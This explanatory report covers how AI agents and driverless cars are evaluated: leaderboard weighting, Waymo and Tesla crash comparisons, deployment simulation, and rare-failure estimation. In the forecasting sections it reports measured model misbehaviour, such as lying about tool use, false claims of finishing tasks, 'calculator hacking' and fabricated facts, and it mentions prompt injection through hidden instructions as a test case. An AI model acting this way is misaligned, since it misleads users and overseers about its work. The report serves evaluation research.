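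The 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. Huang compared the usual score with one that gives each project equal weight. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks, and one called TRAE solved 78.8%. With equal weights, TRAE leads by 78.0% to 76.8%. But the 95% intervals run from 69.0% to 83.3% for the Claude agent and from 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE, so we can't tell from these data which is better on either mix.

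The ten highest-scoring agents form 45 pairs. Equal weighting moved the estimated lead by at least 2 points in 31 of them.

| Result for the top ten on SWE-bench Verified | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Stable | 5 |
| Target-sensitive | 1 |
| Underpowered | 39 |

Even the five stable results depend on testing each pair separately. If all ten agents were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero on average. When Huang widened the intervals to account for testing all 45 pairs, none excluded zero. Someone searching the leaderboard for a winner needs the wider intervals, though the narrower one is fine for a single pair chosen in advance.

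These are the top ten of 134 entries, so their scores were bound to be close. Agents further apart may be much easier to rank. Most of the close ranks were undecided rather than reversed, so the leaderboard's order may be right, but its data don't establish it.

*AgentRewardBench* contains graded runs of agents that work on websites. Huang compared four agents on four groups of tasks and found that one, based on Llama 3.3, had no runs in the group that requires understanding images, so no comparison of all four could include that group. With the other three groups weighted equally, the agents stayed in the same order but every score fell. The leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 33.9% to 30.0%. Of the six pairwise comparisons between agents, four were stable and two were underpowered.

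Changing the judge had a larger effect than changing the mix. Human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an automatic judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o first. The automatic judge passed 18% of the runs that experts had failed. A second automatic method, which checked the final result with code, rejected 42% of the runs that experts had passed. Reweighting can't correct such errors, but if experts have graded some of the runs, the evaluator can use those grades to estimate how the judge errs and adjust the judge's scores.

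Other details of a test can matter more than the mix. On *tau2-bench*, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, giving the three kinds of work equal weight changed scores by at most 2.2 points. But the success rate of one model, o4-mini, on the phone-company tasks ranged from 42% to 99% across four test settings. The best choice also changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini if the buyer would give up more than about 5 points of success to save a dollar per run.

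A report on the shop's two agents could state that agent A succeeded on 84% of requests and agent B on 83%, as graded by the shop's own staff, for a mix of 70% clothes and 30% electronics by number of requests. It would add that the interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points, that A's lead is below the 2-point margin, and that the lead disappears if electronics reach 40% of requests. It should also give the separate success rates for clothes and electronics, so that another shop can apply its own weights.

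### Different winners in different contexts

Some evaluators would rather publish several winners than choose weights. Much of this work uses votes from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. A standard leaderboard there gives each model one score and uses the scores to predict which model wins each vote. This assumes that if people prefer model A to model B and model B to model C, they also prefer A to C.

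A group of people may not follow that rule even if each person does. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single ranking can represent all three majorities.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, replace the single score with a game. Two players each choose a model, possibly at random, and try to choose one preferred by more users than the other player's. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing the odds of choosing each model, and every model with a positive chance of being chosen counts as a winner. In the example, all three models win, with a chance of one third each. If one model beats every other one-to-one, it is the only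 winner.

The equilibrium can differ between contexts. Ma and colleagues applied this method to 17,480 LM Arena votes on 15 models. Among English prompts without mathematics or detailed instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only winner when the prompt didn't involve code, and DeepSeek R1 was the only winner when it did. When they divided all the votes by whether the prompt involved code, 90% of the equilibrium's probability went to different models in the two groups. Dividing the votes by whether the prompt contained detailed instructions did not change the equilibrium.

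Ma and colleagues call these results descriptive because nobody knows the true equilibria on LM Arena. They also calculated the winners directly from the votes in each context, and these sometimes differed from the winners their method found. For English prompts with detailed instructions but no code or mathematics, their method divided most of the probability between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the direct calculation gave 58% to GPT-4.1. A context needed only 100 votes to be included, and fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a context could have as few as about one vote per pair. With so few votes, some contexts would have different winners by chance alone.

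*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small collection of rankings instead of a single global one. It defines a ranking as "covering" a vote if the ranking gives the model that won a high enough chance of winning. On about 89,000 LM Arena votes, five rankings together covered over 96%, compared with 21% for the single ranking fitted to all the votes, at the same threshold. The comparison favours the collection, because only one of its five rankings has to fit each vote. In principle, a ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse could together cover every vote, even if the voters chose at random.

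Their finding about language is more useful. Votes agreed much more within a language or language family than in random groups, and Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 among users of Afro-Asiatic languages. Grouping votes by task alone increased agreement only a little, whereas Ma and colleagues found a large difference between coding and other prompts. The two teams used different measures on votes from the same source, so an evaluator should be cautious about either team's list of important contexts.

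In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) keep one list but choose its top k models so that only a small share of users, at most roughly proportional to 1/k, prefer any given excluded model to all k. This protects large minorities whose favourite model would score badly on average.

These alternatives help a company that can send each request to a different agent. If the shop uses A for clothes and B for electronics, it will succeed on 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 76% = 85.8% of requests, more than with either agent alone. A shop that can install only one agent still has to decide how much weight to give each context.

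### Tesla's Autopilot and the type of road

Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers raise the same questions with much more data. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. From 2018, Tesla published the average distance between crashes for driving with Autopilot and for driving without Autopilot but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Over 11 quarters, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

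Goodall (2023) points out in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* that people mostly use Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. One study of Boston-area drivers found that 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot was on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the distance driven manually.

Tesla didn't publish separate crash rates for each type of road, so Goodall had to borrow some information. In a large study of American drivers, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways. Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot. If f is the freeway crash rate, Autopilot's overall rate is then

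0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f

For the first quarter of 2021, this has to equal 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, so f is about 22. The same calculation for manual driving gives about 29. Goodall then reweighted both to the mix in the large study, which was 28% freeway.

| First quarter of 2021, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, with safety features |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 23.9 | 48.8 |
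| Estimated freeway rate | 22 | 29 |
| Estimated rate on other roads | 45 | 57 |
| Rate for the national mix of roads | 38.6 | 49.5 |

Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate in two quarters.

Because Goodall assumed the same ratio for both kinds of driving, Autopilot's percentage advantage is the same on every type of road and for every target mix. The data therefore can't show whether Autopilot is safer on freeways and more dangerous elsewhere. Only 7% of Autopilot's distance was on other roads, so even separate crash counts would have given only weak evidence about them.

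Age matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public. Most Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 40 and 74, and very few were under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate. Reweighting to match the ages of all American drivers raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The percentage increase is the same with and without Autopilot because Goodall had no separate age data for the two.

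Goodall did not compare Teslas with other cars because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to match with national data. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier, so some of the remaining 10% may come from easier driving. According to Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), the underlying figures later changed when Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 and replaced its categories.

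### Waymo and human drivers in the same places

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver, so nobody takes over in difficult moments. Its published mileage and crash data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
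| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The benchmark human crash rate for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison. Waymo starts with police records and total distances driven in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The target mix is therefore Waymo's own driving, and the weighted benchmark estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

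The overall benchmark of 3.77 is the average of the five city benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's miles. Waymo's rate is 82% below it, and would be 84% below if each city had equal weight. Because Waymo has the lower rate in every city, any mix of these five cities would put its rate 65% to 90% below the benchmark. The comparison doesn't cover a city with heavy snow, because neither Waymo's data nor the human data include much driving in snow.

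Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest peer-reviewed version of this analysis, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Each figure is for one type of crash over all the miles driven. The crash types aren't groups of cases to reweight, because how a car drives affects which type of crash it has.

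### What counts as a crash

Waymo has had to report far more minor contact than human drivers do. It also always reports its crashes, whereas about 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to include the unreported ones. Without this correction, its overall injury crash rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, which may be wrong for particular cities.

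The result also depends on the severity of the crashes counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer crashes with injuries but only 55% fewer crashes that the police recorded.

Comparisons can also be misleading when the two rates count different things. In 2022, police in the United States recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so there were about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

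The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' in the same locations.

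IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate in the study, a car would have about two crashes over that distance. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to explain, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

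### Which human drivers to compare with

The most common objection to these studies is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA calls the human bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average driver is a reasonable standard for a city that wants to know whether Waymo's taxis are safer than the driving already on its streets, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend needs a different standard. To match Waymo, the friend would have to be in injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver.

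Waymo can also be compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. Human taxi drivers might be the closest match, but Waymo says there are no public data on their crashes and mileage across enough kinds of crash.

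*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles doesn't make a comparison fair unless the roads and operating conditions also match. Waymo can't yet match time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis drive more at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears, while if they drive less at night, the advantage is smaller.

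For the rarest outcomes, there still isn't enough data to judge each city separately. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A car as dangerous as those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for all five cities combined, where Waymo had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had 58.

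None of these results apply to other companies' driverless cars. IIHS had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and others, but couldn't calculate their crash rates because only Waymo had published how far its cars drove without a human driver.

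## Estimating how often an agent fails in real use

Waymo can count crashes because its cars have already driven millions of miles. A developer about to release a new agent has no such record and must use tests to estimate how often the agent will fail.

### Ordinary cases and hard cases

One approach is to test the agent on a random sample of ordinary requests. The share it gets wrong estimates its failure rate in real use, so a shop that expects 100,000 requests a month can work out roughly how many mistakes to expect. Another approach is to test the agent on cases chosen for their difficulty, such as a refund request with hidden instructions to the agent. These tests show how the agent handles situations that a random sample would probably miss, but not how often those situations arise.

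The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of result for several OpenAI models. On a set of hard prompts about hateful content, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time and the older GPT-5.1 did so 15.9% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the two models produced hateful content at almost the same rate, 39 and 38 times per 100,000 replies.

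Hard prompts can also favour newer models when evaluators choose prompts that older models failed. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator builds a test from requests that the old agent always gets wrong, the old agent fails all of them and the new one fails about 1%, although the two agents are equally reliable overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about a set of attacks designed to defeat earlier models, on which those models do worse.

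An evaluator can include results on hard cases in a failure rate if they know how common those cases are. If one request in 1,000 contains hidden instructions and the agent obeys them 5% of the time, these requests cause 5 failures per 100,000 requests. But attackers who find instructions that work will use them again, so the share of such requests will rise. A developer therefore needs to test hard cases even when ordinary traffic contains almost none. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests and adversarial audits alongside methods based on real use.

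### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues estimate failure rates before release with a method called *deployment simulation*. It has five steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is called a *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
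3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. Record the rates as a forecast, and freeze both the forecast and the grading instructions.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The prefixes come from real users, so the target mix is recent traffic and nobody has to invent cases or choose their weights. The new model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests.

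The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crimes and false claims to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for them.

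The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a forecast before release, then improved the simulation and registered a new one on April 20, 2026. The final forecast came after the release but was still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's hard prompts, which covered nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

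Only the simulation was right in five cases, and there were no cases where only the hard prompts were right. Three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the hard prompts, so the prompts couldn't show a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. But a developer could, with no effort, forecast that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did not do better overall on the measure the researchers chose in advance.

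| Cases per 100,000 replies | "No change" forecast | Simulation forecast | Real GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model does sums with its web browser while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

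The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It beat a prediction of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will be in. A large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, but these results don't justify relying on its exact size.

### Changed traffic or an imperfect simulation

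A forecast can be wrong because users send different requests after the release, or because the simulation differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running another simulation after release, with prefixes from the new model's own conversations. This gives three rates:

- F, the forecast, from the new model on old traffic
- S, the simulated rate for the new model on its own traffic
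- R, the real rate

They are related by

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F and S come from the same model and simulator, so the difference between them reflects the change in traffic. S and R come from the same model and period of use, so the difference between them reflects flaws in the simulation and some chance variation.

Suppose F is 20 per 100,000, S is 10 and R is 30. The change in traffic doubled the forecast and the flaws in the simulation made it three times too low, so together they left it too low by a factor of only 1.5. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate even when it contains two larger errors, because they partly cancel.

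For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real service, a problem they have since fixed.

A developer can also reduce this kind of error by simulating both the old and the new model. If the simulator doubles both rates, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this comparison to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. Fixing a forecast in advance is of little use unless the developer can still measure the outcome in the same way.

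Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on other systems. Letting an unreleased refund agent use the real payment system could cause the losses the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the results from the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It picked wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

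Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's logs, so the researchers repeated the chatbot forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. A company that already uses an agent can get better forecasts by replaying its own requests.

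Replaying old logs can't fully show how people will use an agent's new abilities. If a shop's new agent can also arrange exchanges, customers will send requests that don't appear in those logs. The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, so it can miss failures that build up over a long run.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 uses. The chance that 1,000 independent tests show no failures is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. But ten million uses would produce roughly 100 failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a system with a billion users can produce many failures even if each failure has a one-in-a-billion chance.

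An evaluator who sees no failures can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3/n. At any higher rate, n tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
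|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The true rate could be far below an upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Measuring a rate to within about 20% requires observing around 100 failures, which would take about ten million tests if the rate is 1 in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In the 700,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.4, a behaviour at that rate would appear only three or four times.

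The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure and a run contains 200 actions, about 1 run in 500 will contain a failure.

The 3/n rule also requires independent tests. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gives models the same prompts many times, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on another try. Broadwater treats the replies as independent but warns that if they are correlated, estimates of uncertainty will be too optimistic. Suppose an evaluator runs ten prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If the agent always fails on some prompts and never on others, the 1,000 runs provide no more information than ten tests. The upper limit on the failure rate across the wider population of prompts is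 then about 26%, instead of 0.3%.

### Making a rare failure common

An evaluator who knows what kind of failure to look for may be able to estimate its rate with far fewer tests. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) partly reverse a model's safety training, then go further in the same direction until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate there and use it to estimate the rate in the trained model.

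In their main example, the model must write code that compares two secret strings. An ordinary comparison can take longer when more characters match, which may help an attacker guess the secret. The researchers trained the model, Qwen3-8B, to use a safer function, and they count an ordinary comparison as a failure. The trained model usually produces no failures in two thousand tests.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. ALE combines the probabilities from before and after training:

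log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the original one. Values above 0 exaggerate whatever the training suppressed.

The researchers first try many values of α without checking any answers for failures. They measure how far the model's output has moved from the original and use this to choose a value just before the failure rate should start to level off. In the example, they chose 4.5, checked 1,024 answers at that value, and found 124 failures (12%). They can also calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with α from the token probabilities in the failed answers, so one batch is enough to draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to α = −1.

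Suppose that lowering α by 1 divides the failure rate by five. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so its failure rate would be 12.1% ÷ 5^5.5, or 1.7 in 100,000. If each step divided the rate by six instead, the answer would be 0.6 in 100,000. A small error in the slope causes a much larger error in the estimate. The true relationship also may not be a straight line.

Still, when Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of the method's estimates with direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three. With about 1,000 checked answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Measuring rates that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

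ALE also produces an estimate by reweighting the failures. If a failed answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the trained one, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this technique with deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate harmful-output rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reweighting can be very inaccurate if the altered model rarely makes some of the trained model's mistakes. Reichherzer and colleagues found reweighting more accurate than the straight line for short pieces of code, but the straight line avoided large errors for longer code that could fail in several ways.

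These methods need a precise definition of the failure, so they can't replace the search for unknown problems. ALE also needs the full token probabilities from both versions of the model, which outside evaluators can get only if the developer releases the models or gives them access. The methods estimate a rate for particular prompts, so to estimate the rate in real use, the evaluator must still draw the prompts from real traffic.

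In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't require access to the model's internals, but its prompts are artificially generated. They describe their results as controlled comparisons between models, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

The best method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion in very small models. A method that tended to overestimate these probabilities did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased method usually did better when the penalties were about equal. A developer deciding whether to release an agent may reasonably prefer a method that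 tends to overestimate.

### Failures that happen all at once

Even an accurate average failure rate can hide a large risk. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each of which does one task a day. In one case, each copy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day. In another, all the copies share a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered each day, which would make every copy fail.

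| | Average failures per day | Days with no failures | Likely worst day in 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 37% | 6 or 7 failures |
| Shared flaw | 1 | 99.99% | 10,000 failures, if the flaw is triggered |

Twenty-seven years is about 10,000 days, so the company should expect roughly 10,000 failures over that time in either case. Independent failures would occur about once a day, so staff could correct them, while the shared flaw would most likely cause none for years and then 10,000 in a single morning.

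Copies of an agent share a model, instructions and software, so they can all fail together. For example, a payment system might change its date format and confuse every copy on the same morning. If the company had run 30,000 tests the previous afternoon without a failure, it could put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of independent failures, but those tests would count as only one test for a flaw that depends on the day.

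Failure rates in real use change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical week-to-week variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of it. An evaluator should therefore spread tests over different days, software versions and tool conditions, and test what happens when a shared service breaks.

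The results should include the number of failures per day across all copies, as well as the rate per task. A tail score over whole days would also show the difference, since the worst 1% of days average about 4 failures in the first case and 100 in the second. If the danger comes from updates, the company can limit it by updating a few copies first. This may prevent 10,000 simultaneous failures without changing each copy's chance of failing.

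### When one group has most of the failures

Failures can also be concentrated in one group of users. Suppose a shop's agent handles a million requests a month, 10,000 of them in Welsh. It fails on 5% of the Welsh requests and 0.01% of the others, which makes 500 failures in Welsh and 99 in other languages. The overall failure rate is 0.06%, but more than 80% of the failures occur in the 1% of requests that are in Welsh.

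The low overall rate does little to excuse these failures, because the shop can recognise a Welsh request before the agent answers it. It could send those requests to its staff and keep using the agent for the rest. If the same 599 failures were scattered among requests that nobody could tell apart in advance, the shop would have to accept them, improve the agent or stop using it altogether.

The shop still has to consider cost. If staff cost $5 more per request than the agent, having them handle the Welsh requests would cost $50,000 a month, or $100 for each failure avoided if they make no mistakes. That is clearly worthwhile if a failure loses a customer a $500 refund, but less clearly so if it delays an answer by an hour. The shop should also consider who would get the bad answers. When every customer has a small chance of one, they may all gain from a cheaper service. But if the agent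 handles the Welsh requests, Welsh speakers would get much worse service every month to make the service cheaper for other people.

Some groups need a separate result because the same failure would harm them more. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra separately for users under 18, with stricter standards on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI warns that these tests use difficult cases and don't measure how often the failures occur in typical use. Estimating that rate would take a representative sample of conversations with teenagers.

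A random sample of all users may contain too few members of a small group to give a useful estimate for them. A sample of 100,000 of the shop's requests would include only about 1,000 in Welsh. Even if the agent answered all 1,000 correctly, it could still be failing on 0.3% of Welsh requests, or 30 a month.

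## Scoring a single choice by what the agent could see

Suppose an agent can play safe and get $0, or take a gamble that wins $10 with probability 90% and loses $50 with probability 10%. The gamble is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50, or $4 on average, so an agent that knows the odds should take it. But a grader who looks only at results will mark the choice as a mistake in the 10% of runs where the gamble loses.

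The same grader will also miss real mistakes. If the chance of losing were 20%, the gamble would be worth −$2, yet four runs in five would still end in a win.

An evaluator can grade the decision itself by its *shortfall*, which is the conditional score of the best available action minus that of the chosen action. Taking the first gamble has a shortfall of $0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a shortfall of $4.

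### Outcome bias

People find it hard to grade decisions this way. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of decisions, including the odds and the result, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chooses heart surgery that will relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

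Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose either a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, students rated his choice an average of 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected their ratings when he took the $200. They rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

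The researchers asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of that experiment with 692 people, also found that outcomes affected ratings. Telling graders to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough. It is safer to give them only the record up to the moment of choice.

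Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome may suggest a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Outcomes also help people learn the odds. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the gamble loses 10% of the time and a 20% chance that it loses 30% of the time. The gamble is then worth $1.60. After one loss, the probability of the worse odds rises to 43%, and the gamble is worth about −$1.14. The agent was right to gamble the first time but should refuse the next time.

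### Every decision in a card game

In small card games, a computer can calculate what a player should believe and how good each action is. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) used these calculations to grade three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including two simple kinds of poker, against four computer opponents.

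The reference policy comes from an algorithm called CFR+, which plays a game against itself many times and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. Its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

At each decision, the model chose an action. A separate request then asked it for probabilities over what the opponent was hiding, without showing it the action. Kingston and colleagues scored the two answers separately:

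- *Belief error* is the distance between the model's stated probabilities and the correct ones for an opponent who follows the reference policy.
- *Belief–action consistency* is how often the model's action was a best choice given its own stated belief.

Kuhn poker, the simplest of the games, illustrates the first measure. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, each player gets one card, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Suppose a player with the queen checks and the opponent bets. In equilibrium, the opponent bets with every king and a third of jacks, so the chance of a king is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%. A model that assigns the king a 50% chance has a belief error of 0.25, because a quarter of the total probability would have to move from the jack to the king to match the equilibrium probabilities.

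The models' average errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. Giving every possibility the same probability would have produced an error of about 0.34. But a player who never updated the probabilities from the deal would have had an error of only 0.17 to 0.23. By this measure, all three models would have done better to ignore how their opponents played.

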